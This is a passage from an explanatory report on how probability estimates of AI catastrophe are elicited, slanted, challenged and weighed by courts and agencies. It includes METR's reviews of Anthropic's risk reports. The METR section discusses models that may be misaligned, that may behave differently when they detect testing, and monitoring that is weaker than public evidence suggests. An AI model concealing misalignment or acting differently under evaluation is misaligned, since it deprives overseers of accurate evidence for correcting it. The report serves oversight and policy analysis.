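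In the running example, the developer's estimate of 1 in 10,000 makes it look nearly certain that no catastrophe will happen. Lohn's method lets an analyst discount an expert's view for unreliability and count the discount as ignorance. If we treat the developer's 95% confidence as its reliability, the Belief in catastrophe stays at about 1 in 10,000, but the Plausibility rises to about 5%. Ord and colleagues have to guess the risk if the argument fails to reach their 6 in 10,000. Lohn's method doesn't require that guess, and an adjudicator can see how much is unknown from the wide gap between Belief and Plausibility.

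Combining several experts' estimates is harder. One technique, Dempster's rule, suits experts with independent evidence. It multiplies the weights they give to each outcome, discards the combinations that contradict each other, and rescales the rest. Lohn applies it to two experts who put the chance of catastrophe at 15% and 20% and give no weight to "don't know". The result is 4.2%, lower than either estimate, because the rule treats each expert's view that catastrophe is unlikely as separate evidence against it.

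If the developer puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 and an expert warns that it is 1 in 50, the same rule combines their estimates into about 1 in 490,000. The expert's warning would make the risk look almost fifty times smaller than the developer had said. Yager's rule, an alternative, treats contradictions between the estimates as ignorance. It gives a similarly tiny Belief but a Plausibility of about 2%, which at least preserves the warning. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling for two experts who have read the same test reports, because their evidence is not independent.

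Lohn admits that the rules can produce paradoxes and that no single one suits every case. Experts have also had less practice at judging Belief and Plausibility than at judging probability, so their answers might be less accurate. In the most useful part of the brief, which needs no mathematics, Lohn advises policymakers to keep asking how likely a catastrophe is, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not. A developer whose estimate of 1 in 10,000 came mostly from a lack of bad news would find the last question hard to answer.

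## How interested parties can distort or attack an estimate

An elicited probability depends on choices that often have no single correct answer: whom to ask, how to word the questions, which past cases to compare with, and how to combine the replies. An interested party can make each choice in its own favour without lying. Its opponent can then attack the figure even if it is sound.

### Moving the figure without lying

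The simplest way to distort an estimate is to choose panellists who are likely to give the desired answer. An organiser who knew the results of the 2022 forecasting tournament could lower a panel's estimate of extinction risk about eightfold by inviting superforecasters instead of AI experts, even if every panellist answered sincerely.

Experts' estimates also tend to shift toward numbers they have just seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In the classic demonstration, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop on a number, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was above or below it, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. A company's own risk estimate looks far more relevant than a number from a wheel, so experts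 who read it in their briefing papers may well stay closer to it. A questionnaire can have the same effect. If its options run from 1 in 1,000 down to 1 in 10 million, an expert who was thinking of 1 in 50 may suspect she has misunderstood something and lower her estimate.

The choice of past cases, or reference class, can matter even more. The developer in the running example assumes that 1 in 1,000 of the attempts that get past its safeguards will kill 50 or more people. Suppose that figure comes from a database of 2,000 past plots, two of which killed that many. If 1,800 of the plots were hoaxes or threats that nobody tried to carry out, the rate among real attempts is 2 in 200, or 1 in 100, which is the opposing expert's figure. Both rates are calculated correctly, but leaving out the hoaxes and empty threats raises the yearly risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 if every other input stays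 the same. The expected loss then rises from $1 million to $10 million, which equals the cost of halting deployment.

The smaller class is right here because the developer also assumed ten *serious* attempts a year. It excluded hoaxes when counting attempts but included them when estimating how often attempts succeed. An adjudicator can catch this by asking which attempts each input includes.

After the answers are in, a party can still choose how to combine them. The arithmetic mean of the two sides' estimates is about seven times the geometric mean. A party that uses a panel of language models instead of people can also run it many times, changing the model, the professional roles or the wording, and report only the run it likes. Repeating a run without changes may not help much, since the panel that Barrett and colleagues built gave nearly the same answers each time. Suppose the changes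 typically move the answer up or down by a factor of three, and the middle answer is 1 in 10,000. If the logarithms of the answers follow a bell curve, the lowest of 20 runs would average about 1 in 78,000. Running 20 simulated panels might take an afternoon, while 20 human panels would be expensive and many people would know about them.

The effects of these choices multiply, so five decisions that each halve the estimate reduce it by a factor of 32 together, though each might look reasonable on its own.

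A party can also choose how to describe the result. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two. It said the true figure could plausibly be higher, although Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. The evaluation group METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. "Less than two" was accurate, but METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more.

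METR's estimate depended heavily on how it analyzed the data. Its main calculation, based on benchmark scores, put the speed-up at about 1.9, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty was distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A party that wanted a particular answer could have picked one of these alternatives and reported its estimate with a credible-looking interval.

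Some figures are slanted by accident. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that the company's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as negative. METR also criticised the survey's framing, small sample and coarse answer options. An adjudicator can correct such an error without deciding whether anyone intended it.

### Splitting and lumping the outcomes

The list of outcomes that experts see affects their answers too. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has some "support", roughly the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is:

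support for A / (support for A + support for B)

Splitting a description into parts, which psychologists call unpacking, usually increases its support because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked. Brenner and Koehler explain that support theory distinguishes a description that lists its components from one that covers the same possibilities without listing them.

Suppose that in an expert's mind "a catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "no catastrophe" has a support of 99, so the probability of a catastrophe is 1%. If the organiser instead asks about "a cyberattack, a poisoning or an industrial accident that kills 50 people", the support might rise to 1.8 and the probability to about 1.8%. The organiser could also keep "a catastrophe" as it is and split "no catastrophe" into cases where the attackers lose interest, the safeguards stop them, the police arrest them or the weapon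 fails. If that raised the support for "no catastrophe" to 150, the probability of a catastrophe would fall to about 0.7%.

In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students estimated how likely a random death in the United States was to have various causes. Those who judged "natural causes" as a whole gave an average of 58%. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages of 22%, 18% and 33% added up to 73%. Experts also give higher totals when possibilities are listed separately. Doctors at Stanford read about a patient with abdominal pain and gave probabilities for a list of diagnoses. When the list named only two, they put the chance of "none of the above" at 50%. When it named three more, they gave a total of 69% to those three and "none of the above", which together covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the shorter list.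 In another experiment, when people with experience of planning searches for missing persons considered the ways someone could have left the search area, they gave a higher probability that it had happened.

Leaving items off a list can have a larger effect. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed a group of people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, and the group assigned about 8% to "all other problems". A second group saw the diagram without several branches that the first group had given a total of 39%. The second group should have assigned about 47% to "all other problems", but assigned only 14%. A safety case that lists three routes to catastrophe and groups the rest under "other" could easily mislead a panel in the same way, because experts tend to underestimate what the list leaves out.

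Later experimenters found that unpacking a category by naming unlikely examples may also lower the estimate for the whole category, perhaps because people judge the whole by those examples. An organiser who wanted a low figure could therefore ask about "a catastrophe, such as a poisoned reservoir or a hijacked satellite".

These effects are modest compared with the 200-fold disagreement in the running example. The students' totals differed by a factor of about 1.26. If unpacking raised both probabilities in the developer's calculation by that factor, the yearly risk would go from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 6,300. That ratio may not hold for very rare events, because the experiments mostly concerned common ones. Tversky and Koehler also found that the effect is weaker when people estimate frequencies, so an organiser could reduce it by asking how many of 10,000 similar deployments would end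 in catastrophe.

### Attacking a sound estimate

A party that cannot produce a better estimate can try to make the other side's look worthless. Suppose an expert testifies against a developer that the yearly risk of a catastrophe is probably 1 in 50, but could be anywhere from 1 in 500 to 1 in 10. The developer's lawyer gets her to agree that the top of her range is fifty times the bottom, that no such catastrophe has ever happened and that respected colleagues disagree with her. The lawyer then suggests that she simply doesn't know. Her answers are all true, but they don't show that her estimate is useless. If halting deployment is justified whenever the risk is above 1 in 1,000, her estimate supports halting, because her whole range is above that.

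A lawyer can attack a developer's estimate by asking the developer's expert whether he can rule out a catastrophe. Any honest expert would have to say no, whether the risk was 1 in 10 million or 1 in 50.

Hiring an opposing expert can make a settled question look open. Even if 95 out of 100 qualified people would put the risk near one figure, each side can find someone to support its position, and the adjudicator will hear one expert from each. This can happen without any dishonesty by the experts, because the distortion comes from how they were selected.

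Being hired by one side may also change what an expert thinks. In 2013 Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues paid about a hundred forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files on standard scales of the risk of reoffending. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The prosecution group tended to give higher risk scores. The researchers had assigned the sides at random, so the difference cannot have come from lawyers picking experts who already agreed with them. If working for one side can sway experts using a fixed scoring scale, it can probably sway those who give a bare probability at least as much.

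Manufactured doubt is the organised form of this attack. In December 1953, as evidence mounted that smoking caused lung cancer, the heads of the big American tobacco companies met in New York and hired a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton. The next month they published an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, saying there was no proof that cigarettes were one of the causes and promising to fund research. Yet a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, one of the companies, had reviewed the published studies in 1953 and told his employer that they tended to confirm the link.

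The industry then paid for research for decades, some of it sound, and kept saying the question was open. In 1969 an executive at Brown & Williamson, another tobacco company, explained the strategy in a memo, writing "Doubt is our product". In 2006 Gladys Kessler, a federal judge, found that the companies had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking, and an appeals court upheld most of that ruling in 2009. Many of the industry's individual statements were true. For example, most smokers do not get lung cancer, and a statistical association does not by itself prove a cause.

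### Telling an attack from a legitimate challenge

A legitimate challenge specifies which step is wrong and what follows if it is. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case did this when they disputed the premise that serious harm requires stealth and cited two disasters that happened without it. An adjudicator can ask any challenger to name the faulty input, give a better value or range, and recalculate the result. Even a correct objection shouldn't change the decision if it leaves the whole range on the same side of the decision threshold.

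It also helps to ask what evidence would satisfy the challenger. Someone who doubts the developer's figure for safeguards might say that 3,000 independent trials by skilled attackers, with no failures, would settle it. By contrast, the tobacco companies called for more research for decades, and no result satisfied them. A challenger should also apply the same standard to both sides' estimates. An expert who rejects an estimate of 1 in 50 because it rests on judgement cannot then rely on an estimate of 1 in 10,000 that also rests on judgement.

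The best evidence of bad faith is usually in a party's private files. Kessler's findings relied heavily on the tobacco companies' internal documents, which outsiders had not seen for most of that time. An adjudicator with power to order disclosure should therefore ask both sides for their internal estimates, earlier drafts and correspondence with experts, including experts they consulted but did not call as witnesses. This includes the side warning of danger, since a competitor could benefit from an inflated estimate that keeps a rival's model off the market.

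Almost every expert in a lawsuit is paid by someone, and a hired critic may still be right. An expert's interest in the outcome is a reason to check the work more closely. An adjudicator who can check it should give the findings more weight than the expert's motive.

### Paying experts to be honest

Economists and statisticians have a partial remedy for slanted estimates called a proper scoring rule. This formula sets a forecaster's payment or fine once the outcome is known, so that forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they really believe. Under a common version, the quadratic rule, the forecaster pays a fine of (r − x)², where r is the reported probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

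An expert who believes an event has a 20% chance of happening expects a fine of 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2², or 0.16, if she reports 20%. If she reports 5%, the fine is tiny when the event doesn't happen but large when it does, and her expected fine rises to 0.1825. If she reports 50%, it rises to 0.25. Whatever she believes, a false report raises her expected fine by the square of the difference between her report and her belief.

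Under a quadratic scoring rule, misreporting a probability raises an expert's expected fine by the square of the difference between the reported probability and the one the expert believes. For rare events, that square is tiny. An expert who believes the risk is 1 in 50 but reports 1 in 10,000 adds only about 0.0004 points to the expected fine. To outweigh a $10,000 bonus for a favourable report, the fine would have to be about $25 million per point, and the expert would owe nearly all of it if the catastrophe happened. Smaller lies add even less to the expected fine, but near a decision threshold they can change the outcome. If an official may halt a model only when the risk exceeds 1 in 1,000, an expert who believes it is 1 in 900 can prevent a halt by reporting 1 in 1,100, which adds about 0.00000004 points. Logarithmic rules punish a near-zero estimate far more if the event happens, but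 someone would still have to collect the fine after a catastrophe.

A scoring rule also needs an outcome to score. If a regulator halts the model because of the 1 in 50 estimate, nobody will find out what would have happened. If the regulator allows deployment, the year will probably pass without a catastrophe even if the expert was right, and the developer will get the better score. If humans went extinct by 2100, nobody would be left to pay the people who had predicted it.

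In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier studies experts who have a stake in the decision their forecasts inform. The example is a division head whose company asks her to estimate demand for a product that her division would develop. She gains influence if the project goes ahead, so she may not report honestly under an ordinary scoring rule. Boutilier proposes compensating the expert for what she loses by reporting honestly. In the simplest version, the payment is the value to her of the decision she would have liked best, given her reported beliefs, minus the value to her of the decision taken.

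Suppose an AI company's expert would gain $100,000 if the regulator allowed deployment and nothing if it halted the model. The regulator could offset this incentive by paying him $100,000 if his report led to a halt. He would then have no financial reason to lie, but none to tell the truth either. Adding an ordinary scoring rule would give him a financial reason to tell the truth.

The scheme requires the regulator to know exactly what the expert stands to gain. Boutilier shows that, in general, a decision-maker without that knowledge cannot guarantee honest reports, although partial knowledge does limit how far an expert has reason to misreport. An AI researcher's interests might include shares, future contracts, friendships and a public reputation for worrying or not worrying about AI. No regulator could price all of these. The scheme would also pay the most to experts with the largest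 conflicts of interest, which the public would probably not accept. Excluding these experts is simpler, but Boutilier points out that decision-makers often have to rely on people with a stake in the outcome. In AI, many of the people who know a model best work for the company that built it.

### Which safeguards help

Scoring experts works better on questions that resolve quickly. Calibration questions, such as the seed questions in Cooke's method, can expose an overconfident expert before anyone relies on the main estimate. They do little to catch a strategic expert, who can answer them honestly and shade only the main estimate. A better test uses questions that feed into the disputed figure and will soon have answers, such as how many of next month's attacks by a hired team will get past the safeguards. An expert who wants a low final figure would then have to accept a worse score to slant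 those answers.

Fixing the plan in advance prevents a party from choosing among results. Before anyone answers, the organiser files the criteria for selecting experts, the exact questions, the list of outcomes, the reference classes, the pooling rule and the number of runs. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found some evidence that such plans matter in large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register that outcome beforehand, only 2 did. Other practices changed over the same years, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

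But a party can write a slanted plan. It could even test many wordings on a panel of language models, then register the one that produces the lowest figure and use it with human experts. The other side should therefore be able to object to the plan before the experts see it.

An independent elicitor, who has no stake in the result and who chooses the panel and runs the questioning, would remove much of this temptation. The elicitor can also test how much a disputed wording affects the estimate instead of trying to settle the dispute. If the developer wants to ask about "a catastrophe" and its opponent wants to list ten kinds, half the experts can answer each version. If the results are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 4,000, the adjudicator can see how much the wording matters.

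The adjudicator should receive every run of the panel and every expert's separate answer along with the final figure. This is easy with language models, because a computer can log each run automatically. Someone other than the interested parties should keep the log, since a party that controls it can leave out the runs it dislikes.

Reviewers paid to find flaws have a different incentive from those who hope the developer will hire them again. Software companies already pay outsiders for each security hole they report. Paying per flaw encourages long lists of trivial ones, so the fee should depend on how much the correction changes the estimate. In the running example, changing ten attacks a year to twenty doubles the risk, while removing the hoaxes from the reference class multiplies it by ten. Someone other than the developer has to judge the claims, because the developer would save money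 by rejecting them.

A review that finds nothing wrong is good evidence only if the reviewers would have found a serious flaw if there were one. One way to check this is to plant errors in a copy of the safety case. If reviewers find only six out of ten planted errors, they have probably missed a fair number of real ones too.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are among the most detailed outside challenges to an AI company's safety claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses words instead of numbers in its case about misalignment, the danger that models pursue aims their developers did not intend. It claims it is "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that affects its behaviour generally and that the company has failed to notice. The report supports this with four smaller claims, drawn from experience with earlier models, experiments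 with deliberately bad training, the training the models actually received, and tests of their behaviour. Each claim is only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they could justify "very unlikely", but only if they do not all share a weakness. One possible weakness is that a model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed this argument for METR in October 2026, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". A year earlier, METR's reviewers had also received written answers and interviewed staff for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic could veto the 2026 review or redact any part of it, but it made no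 redactions. After hearing from the company, METR changed some wording and methodological details but none of its conclusions.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment low. But their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that appeared only in the report's internal version.

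In this review, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not much of the argument for it, and METR's own reason for accepting it will stop applying as models become more capable. An adjudicator who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic would badly misunderstand the review. In May, METR had likewise agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but said that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It had also considered its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

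Deeper access brought a different problem because METR could not show readers most of what mattered. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that in October the company began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could publish everything it wrote in October, but it had seen little. By November it had seen much more, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how far AI was speeding up the company's research. That study disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other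 developers move faster. An adjudicator with the power to read the redacted evidence in private would not have to rely on METR's account of it.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outsiders need evidence about risk to judge the evaluators as well as the companies. If evaluators publish only a verdict, a company can choose a friendly evaluator and nobody will be able to tell. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, thinks that AI companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify, and that investigators should concentrate on producing and publishing evidence.

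Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is already too friendly with AI companies. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to their employees and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Under Anthropic's criteria for independence, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate, but this rule does not cover friendships.

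These ties are a good reason to discount METR's agreement with Anthropic, but not its criticism. A reviewer who has friends at the company and depends on it for access has little to gain by calling its evidence inadequate. Unless METR has some hidden reason to exaggerate, an adjudicator should therefore give more weight to its doubts about Anthropic's methods than to its view that the risk is low.

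## When a court admits a probability estimate as evidence

Before a jury in an American federal court hears an expert's risk estimate, the judge decides whether the method behind it is reliable enough, not whether the estimate is right. A court could admit both the developer's estimate of 1 in 10,000 and the opposing expert's estimate of 1 in 50 and leave the jury to weigh them, even though at least one must be badly wrong. It could also exclude both, in which case the side with the burden of proof would probably lose.

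### The federal test for experts

For much of the twentieth century, many American courts admitted scientific evidence only if specialists generally accepted the method behind it. The Supreme Court replaced that test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). In that case, the parents of two children with serious birth defects blamed Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. More than 30 published studies, covering over 130,000 patients, had found no link between the drug and birth defects. The parents' eight experts relied instead on animal tests, the drug's chemical structure and a new analysis of the published data.

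The Supreme Court told trial judges to check reliability themselves. They should ask whether anyone can test the method, whether other researchers have reviewed it, what its error rate is, whether standards govern its use and whether specialists accept it. The evidence must also "fit" the case, meaning it bears on the question in dispute. A lower court then applied the new test and excluded the parents' experts.

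In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed PCBs, toxic chemicals found in the transformers he repaired. His experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice developed tumours after injections of massive doses. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the experts, because the gap between the studies and their conclusion was too wide and only the experts' word connected the two. It also told appeal courts to overturn such decisions only when a trial judge has abused their discretion. Two judges could therefore rule in opposite ways on the same AI risk estimate, and both rulings could survive an appeal.

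*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty under *Daubert* to every kind of expert, including those who rely on experience. A tyre analyst had looked at a burst tyre, felt it, and concluded that a defect had caused the accident. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude his testimony. It said that experts must be as rigorous in court as in their ordinary work, and that judges may apply whichever *Daubert* questions suit the field. Much of AI safety is closer to the tyre analyst's trade than to drug research, so this may be the most important case for AI risk estimates.

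Federal Rule of Evidence 702 turns these decisions into four requirements. The party offering a qualified expert must show that, more likely than not:

- (a) the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact;
- (b) the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- (c) it comes from reliable principles and methods;
- (d) the opinion applies those methods reliably to the facts of the case.

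The "more likely than not" wording dates from December 2023. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the panel of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to these rules, explains that many courts had treated the requirements as questions of weight, admitting weak testimony and leaving the jury to discount it. The amendment makes clear that the judge must decide whether testimony is reliable before admitting it.

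The phrase applies to the reliability of the testimony, not to the estimate itself or to the developer's 95% confidence in its argument.

### Three versions of one estimate

No court appears to have ruled on a probability from an AI safety case, so this section relies on the rule and on older cases. Suppose the developer has three possible witnesses. A tester would report that none of 299 trial attacks got past the safeguards, which gives a 95% upper bound of 1 in 100 on the attack success rate. A risk analyst would multiply that bound by the expected number of attempts and their lethality to get a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000. A senior researcher would also put the yearly risk at 1 in 10,000, based on her judgment after years of work on such models.

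Under (a), the testimony must help resolve the disputed question, which is the yearly risk of a catastrophe. The analyst and the researcher both address that question, while the tester's bound addresses only one input to it. A judge could admit the bound for that limited purpose and refuse to let the developer present it as proof that deployment is safe. The researcher's figure comes without reasons, so a jury can do little with it except accept or reject it.

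**Facts or data, under (b).** The tester has 299 results, but the opponent may show that they came from a dozen templates and amount to far fewer independent trials. The analyst's calculation is most likely to fail on this requirement because it multiplies a tested rate by two others that may have little data behind them, and one unsupported input makes the product unreliable.

In *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), a small dental implant company said that the university had ruined a clinical trial of its product. The company had made about $101,000 in 1998. Its expert assumed that the company would have become one of the world's leading implant makers, and estimated its lost profits at between $200 million and more than $1 billion. California's supreme court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the forecast as speculation. The arithmetic was fine, but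 nothing in the company's history supported the assumption. California's courts apply their own rules instead of Rule 702, but the case is still relevant because many AI companies have their headquarters there.

The tester does best on the methods requirement in (c), because the formula is standard and has a known error rate. The analyst can point out that nuclear engineers have used probabilistic risk assessment for decades, though its use on AI is new. The developer's 95% confidence in the whole argument would be harder to defend, because different ways of combining the same inputs give different answers and nobody has checked such figures against how often the arguments later held.

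The researcher's unaided judgement is most likely to fail here. The committee's note to Rule 702 requires an expert who relies on experience to explain how that experience leads to the conclusion and why it is a sufficient basis for it. Years of work on models that never caused a catastrophe may explain why she thinks the risk is low, but not why she says 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000. She would have a better chance of meeting this requirement if the figure came from a structured elicitation.

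The tester's bound is most likely to fail under (d), the application requirement, if the developer uses it to describe real attackers. The method is sound, but the test prompts may be no more like real attacks than the injected mice in *Joiner* were like the electrician. The analyst could also fail this requirement by treating two safeguards as independent when one trick defeats both.

On this analysis, a judge would probably admit the tester's bound for its narrow purpose and exclude the researcher's bare number. The judge might admit or exclude the analyst's calculation, depending largely on whether the opponent had been able to check each input. The opposing expert's 1 in 50 comes from the same calculation with different inputs, so a judge who excludes one estimate for lack of data should have a good reason for admitting the other.

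If a court excludes an expert's probability estimate, the expert can usually still testify. The opposing expert could explain, without giving a probability, that a single trick gets past both safeguards or that the test prompts look nothing like real attacks. That explanation may well help the court more than the 1 in 50 estimate would.

Rule 702 also has less effect when a judge decides the facts without a jury, as in a request for an injunction. Many judges in that position let the expert testify and decide afterwards whether the testimony is reliable, since they would have to read the evidence anyway to rule on it. When a claimant seeks a preliminary injunction to stop deployment until trial, federal courts often accept evidence that they would refuse at trial.

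### Estimates made by language models

Rule 702 governs witnesses, and a language model is not a witness. If a human expert relies on a panel of 50 simulated experts, like the one Barrett and colleagues built, the judge can examine the panel as part of the expert's method. The law is less clear if the developer submits the panel's answers through an employee who ran the software and knows nothing about its reliability. The evidence committee thinks Rule 702 might not apply, and the rules on authenticity are easier to satisfy.

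The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules responded with a proposed Rule 707. As first published in August 2025, the rule would apply Rule 702's four requirements to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert, if Rule 702 would cover the same opinion from a witness. According to the law firm Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8 to 1 to publish the draft, with the Justice Department dissenting. The committee then held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments.

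Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. WLF (2026) pointed out that, read literally, the term covers any computer printout. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* reports that the American Association for Justice, a lawyers' group, warned that the term would cover location data and surveillance footage, and that the American Bar Association called the whole rule redundant. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) includes testimony objecting that the draft borrowed vocabulary meant for human witnesses and urging the committee to write standards for machines.

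NACDL (2026), the national association of criminal defence lawyers, raised a more serious objection. It argued that a rule about evidence without experts would encourage parties not to call an expert. A party that offers only a printout gives the other side no expert to question under oath. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Roth seems right, because without a new rule a party can already try to offer the printout alone, and may face a weaker test. The American College of Trial Lawyers supported the rule for a similar reason. ACTL's *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* says that parties should not be able to use AI to get round the safeguards that apply to human experts.

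On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule but redrafted it. The new version covers only "artificial intelligence" and would require the party offering the evidence to warn the other side. That party would "ordinarily" also have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional circumstances a court could rely on other proof, such as validation tests showing a low error rate.

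The committee planned to put this version to AI specialists in the autumn. It met in Boston on 15 October, but Brinsa's account, *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026), mostly covers a panel on deepfakes, which raise the separate problem of whether recordings and images are authentic. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. Rule 707 therefore remains a draft with no legal force. Even in May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest date any version could take effect more than three years away.

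The draft is still a useful guide to the questions a judge might ask about a simulated panel. Under its explanatory note, courts would consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether it keeps records that let others reproduce the result, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to it. A panel with a complete log of its runs would do well on records, but it would do badly on validation if, like Barrett and colleagues' panel, it had been tested only on general forecasting questions.

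The note also says that if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find the method unreliable. A party could overcome this with validation studies that show a low error rate. A language model's estimate of the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened would probably fail, because there are no outcomes to validate it against. Its estimate of something countable, such as how many of next month's test attacks will succeed, might pass.

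In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York court heard a trust dispute in which an expert had checked his damages figures with a language model, Microsoft's Copilot. He could not remember what he had asked it or explain how it worked, so the other side had no way to check Copilot's answers. The judge tried one investment question in Copilot on three computers and got three different answers, between about $948,000 and $952,000. They differed by less than half a percent, and many human experts differ by more. The judge nevertheless held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence and that the court should hold a hearing on its reliability before admitting it.

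### Agency hearings

Federal agencies do not have to follow the courts' rules of evidence. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs their formal hearings, lets them receive any oral or documentary evidence and requires them to exclude only what is irrelevant, immaterial or unduly repetitious. Their decisions must still rest on reliable evidence. Doubts that might keep an estimate out of court therefore usually affect how much weight it gets at an agency hearing.

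In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), a former construction worker had applied for disability benefits, and an employment expert testified that the economy had about 240,000 bench assembler jobs and 120,000 sorter jobs that he could still do. Her figures came partly from her own surveys for private clients, which she refused to hand over. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that an agency may sometimes rely on an expert's testimony even if she withholds the data behind it. The refusal could make the expert less believable, but it did not automatically disqualify her numbers.

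A hearing on an order to halt an AI model would raise the same problem with more at stake. If the hearing followed ordinary agency practice, the officer would probably receive all three versions of the developer's estimate, along with the opposing expert's 1 in 50. The officer could give the researcher's bare figure almost no weight and explain why in the written decision. A jury gives no reasons, so nobody can tell how much weight it gave a weak number. But if *Biestek* applied, a developer could rely on test data it withheld from its opponent, and the officer would have to decide how much to discount the result.

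Agencies can set stricter rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, admits only evidence that is "relevant, material, and reliable" in its hearings. An AI regulator could adopt that wording and add that an estimate gets no weight unless the other side can see its inputs. This would screen out the worst estimates without a long preliminary dispute over admissibility, which matters if an emergency order lapses after 45 days.

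### English law after *R v T*

English courts have faced the same question about forensic evidence. In *R v T* (2010), a murder case, an examiner compared a shoe mark at the scene with Nike trainers from the suspect's home. He used a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under another. Here the two explanations were that the suspect's shoe made the mark and that some other shoe did. The pattern gave a ratio of 5, because about a fifth of the shoes in the laboratory's database shared it. The size gave 10 and the wear gave 2. The product of the three ratios was 100, which counted on the laboratory's scale as "moderate" support for the first explanation.

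The jury heard the examiner's conclusion in words, without the calculation. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction, holding that the data on shoes were too uncertain for examiners to use such a formula. It distinguished DNA evidence, which has a firm statistical base, and criticised the examiner for not revealing the figures behind his opinion.

Many forensic scientists and statisticians thought the first part of the ruling was a mistake. An examiner who says "moderate support" must have some idea of how common the pattern is, and the formula only makes that idea explicit. If the court bans the formula, the examiner still has to guess, but nobody can see the guess. The critics have the stronger argument, provided that the expert shows the inputs, because a ratio of 100 calculated from three disclosed numbers is easier to challenge than a phrase like "moderate support".

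Applied to AI, the ruling would count heavily against the developer's estimate of 1 in 10,000, which has a much weaker statistical basis than the shoe database provided. It might let the senior researcher say instead that a catastrophe is "very unlikely", though that is a vaguer version of her number. The ruling would thus unjustifiably favor companies that state their safety claims only in words.

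The effect is smaller outside criminal trials. In almost all English civil cases a judge sits without a jury, and the court's main power over experts is to limit their evidence to what the case reasonably requires. It can also order the two sides to share one expert. A dispute between a developer and its neighbours would therefore depend mostly on how much weight the judge gave the estimate, much as it would at an American agency.

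### How strict judges should be

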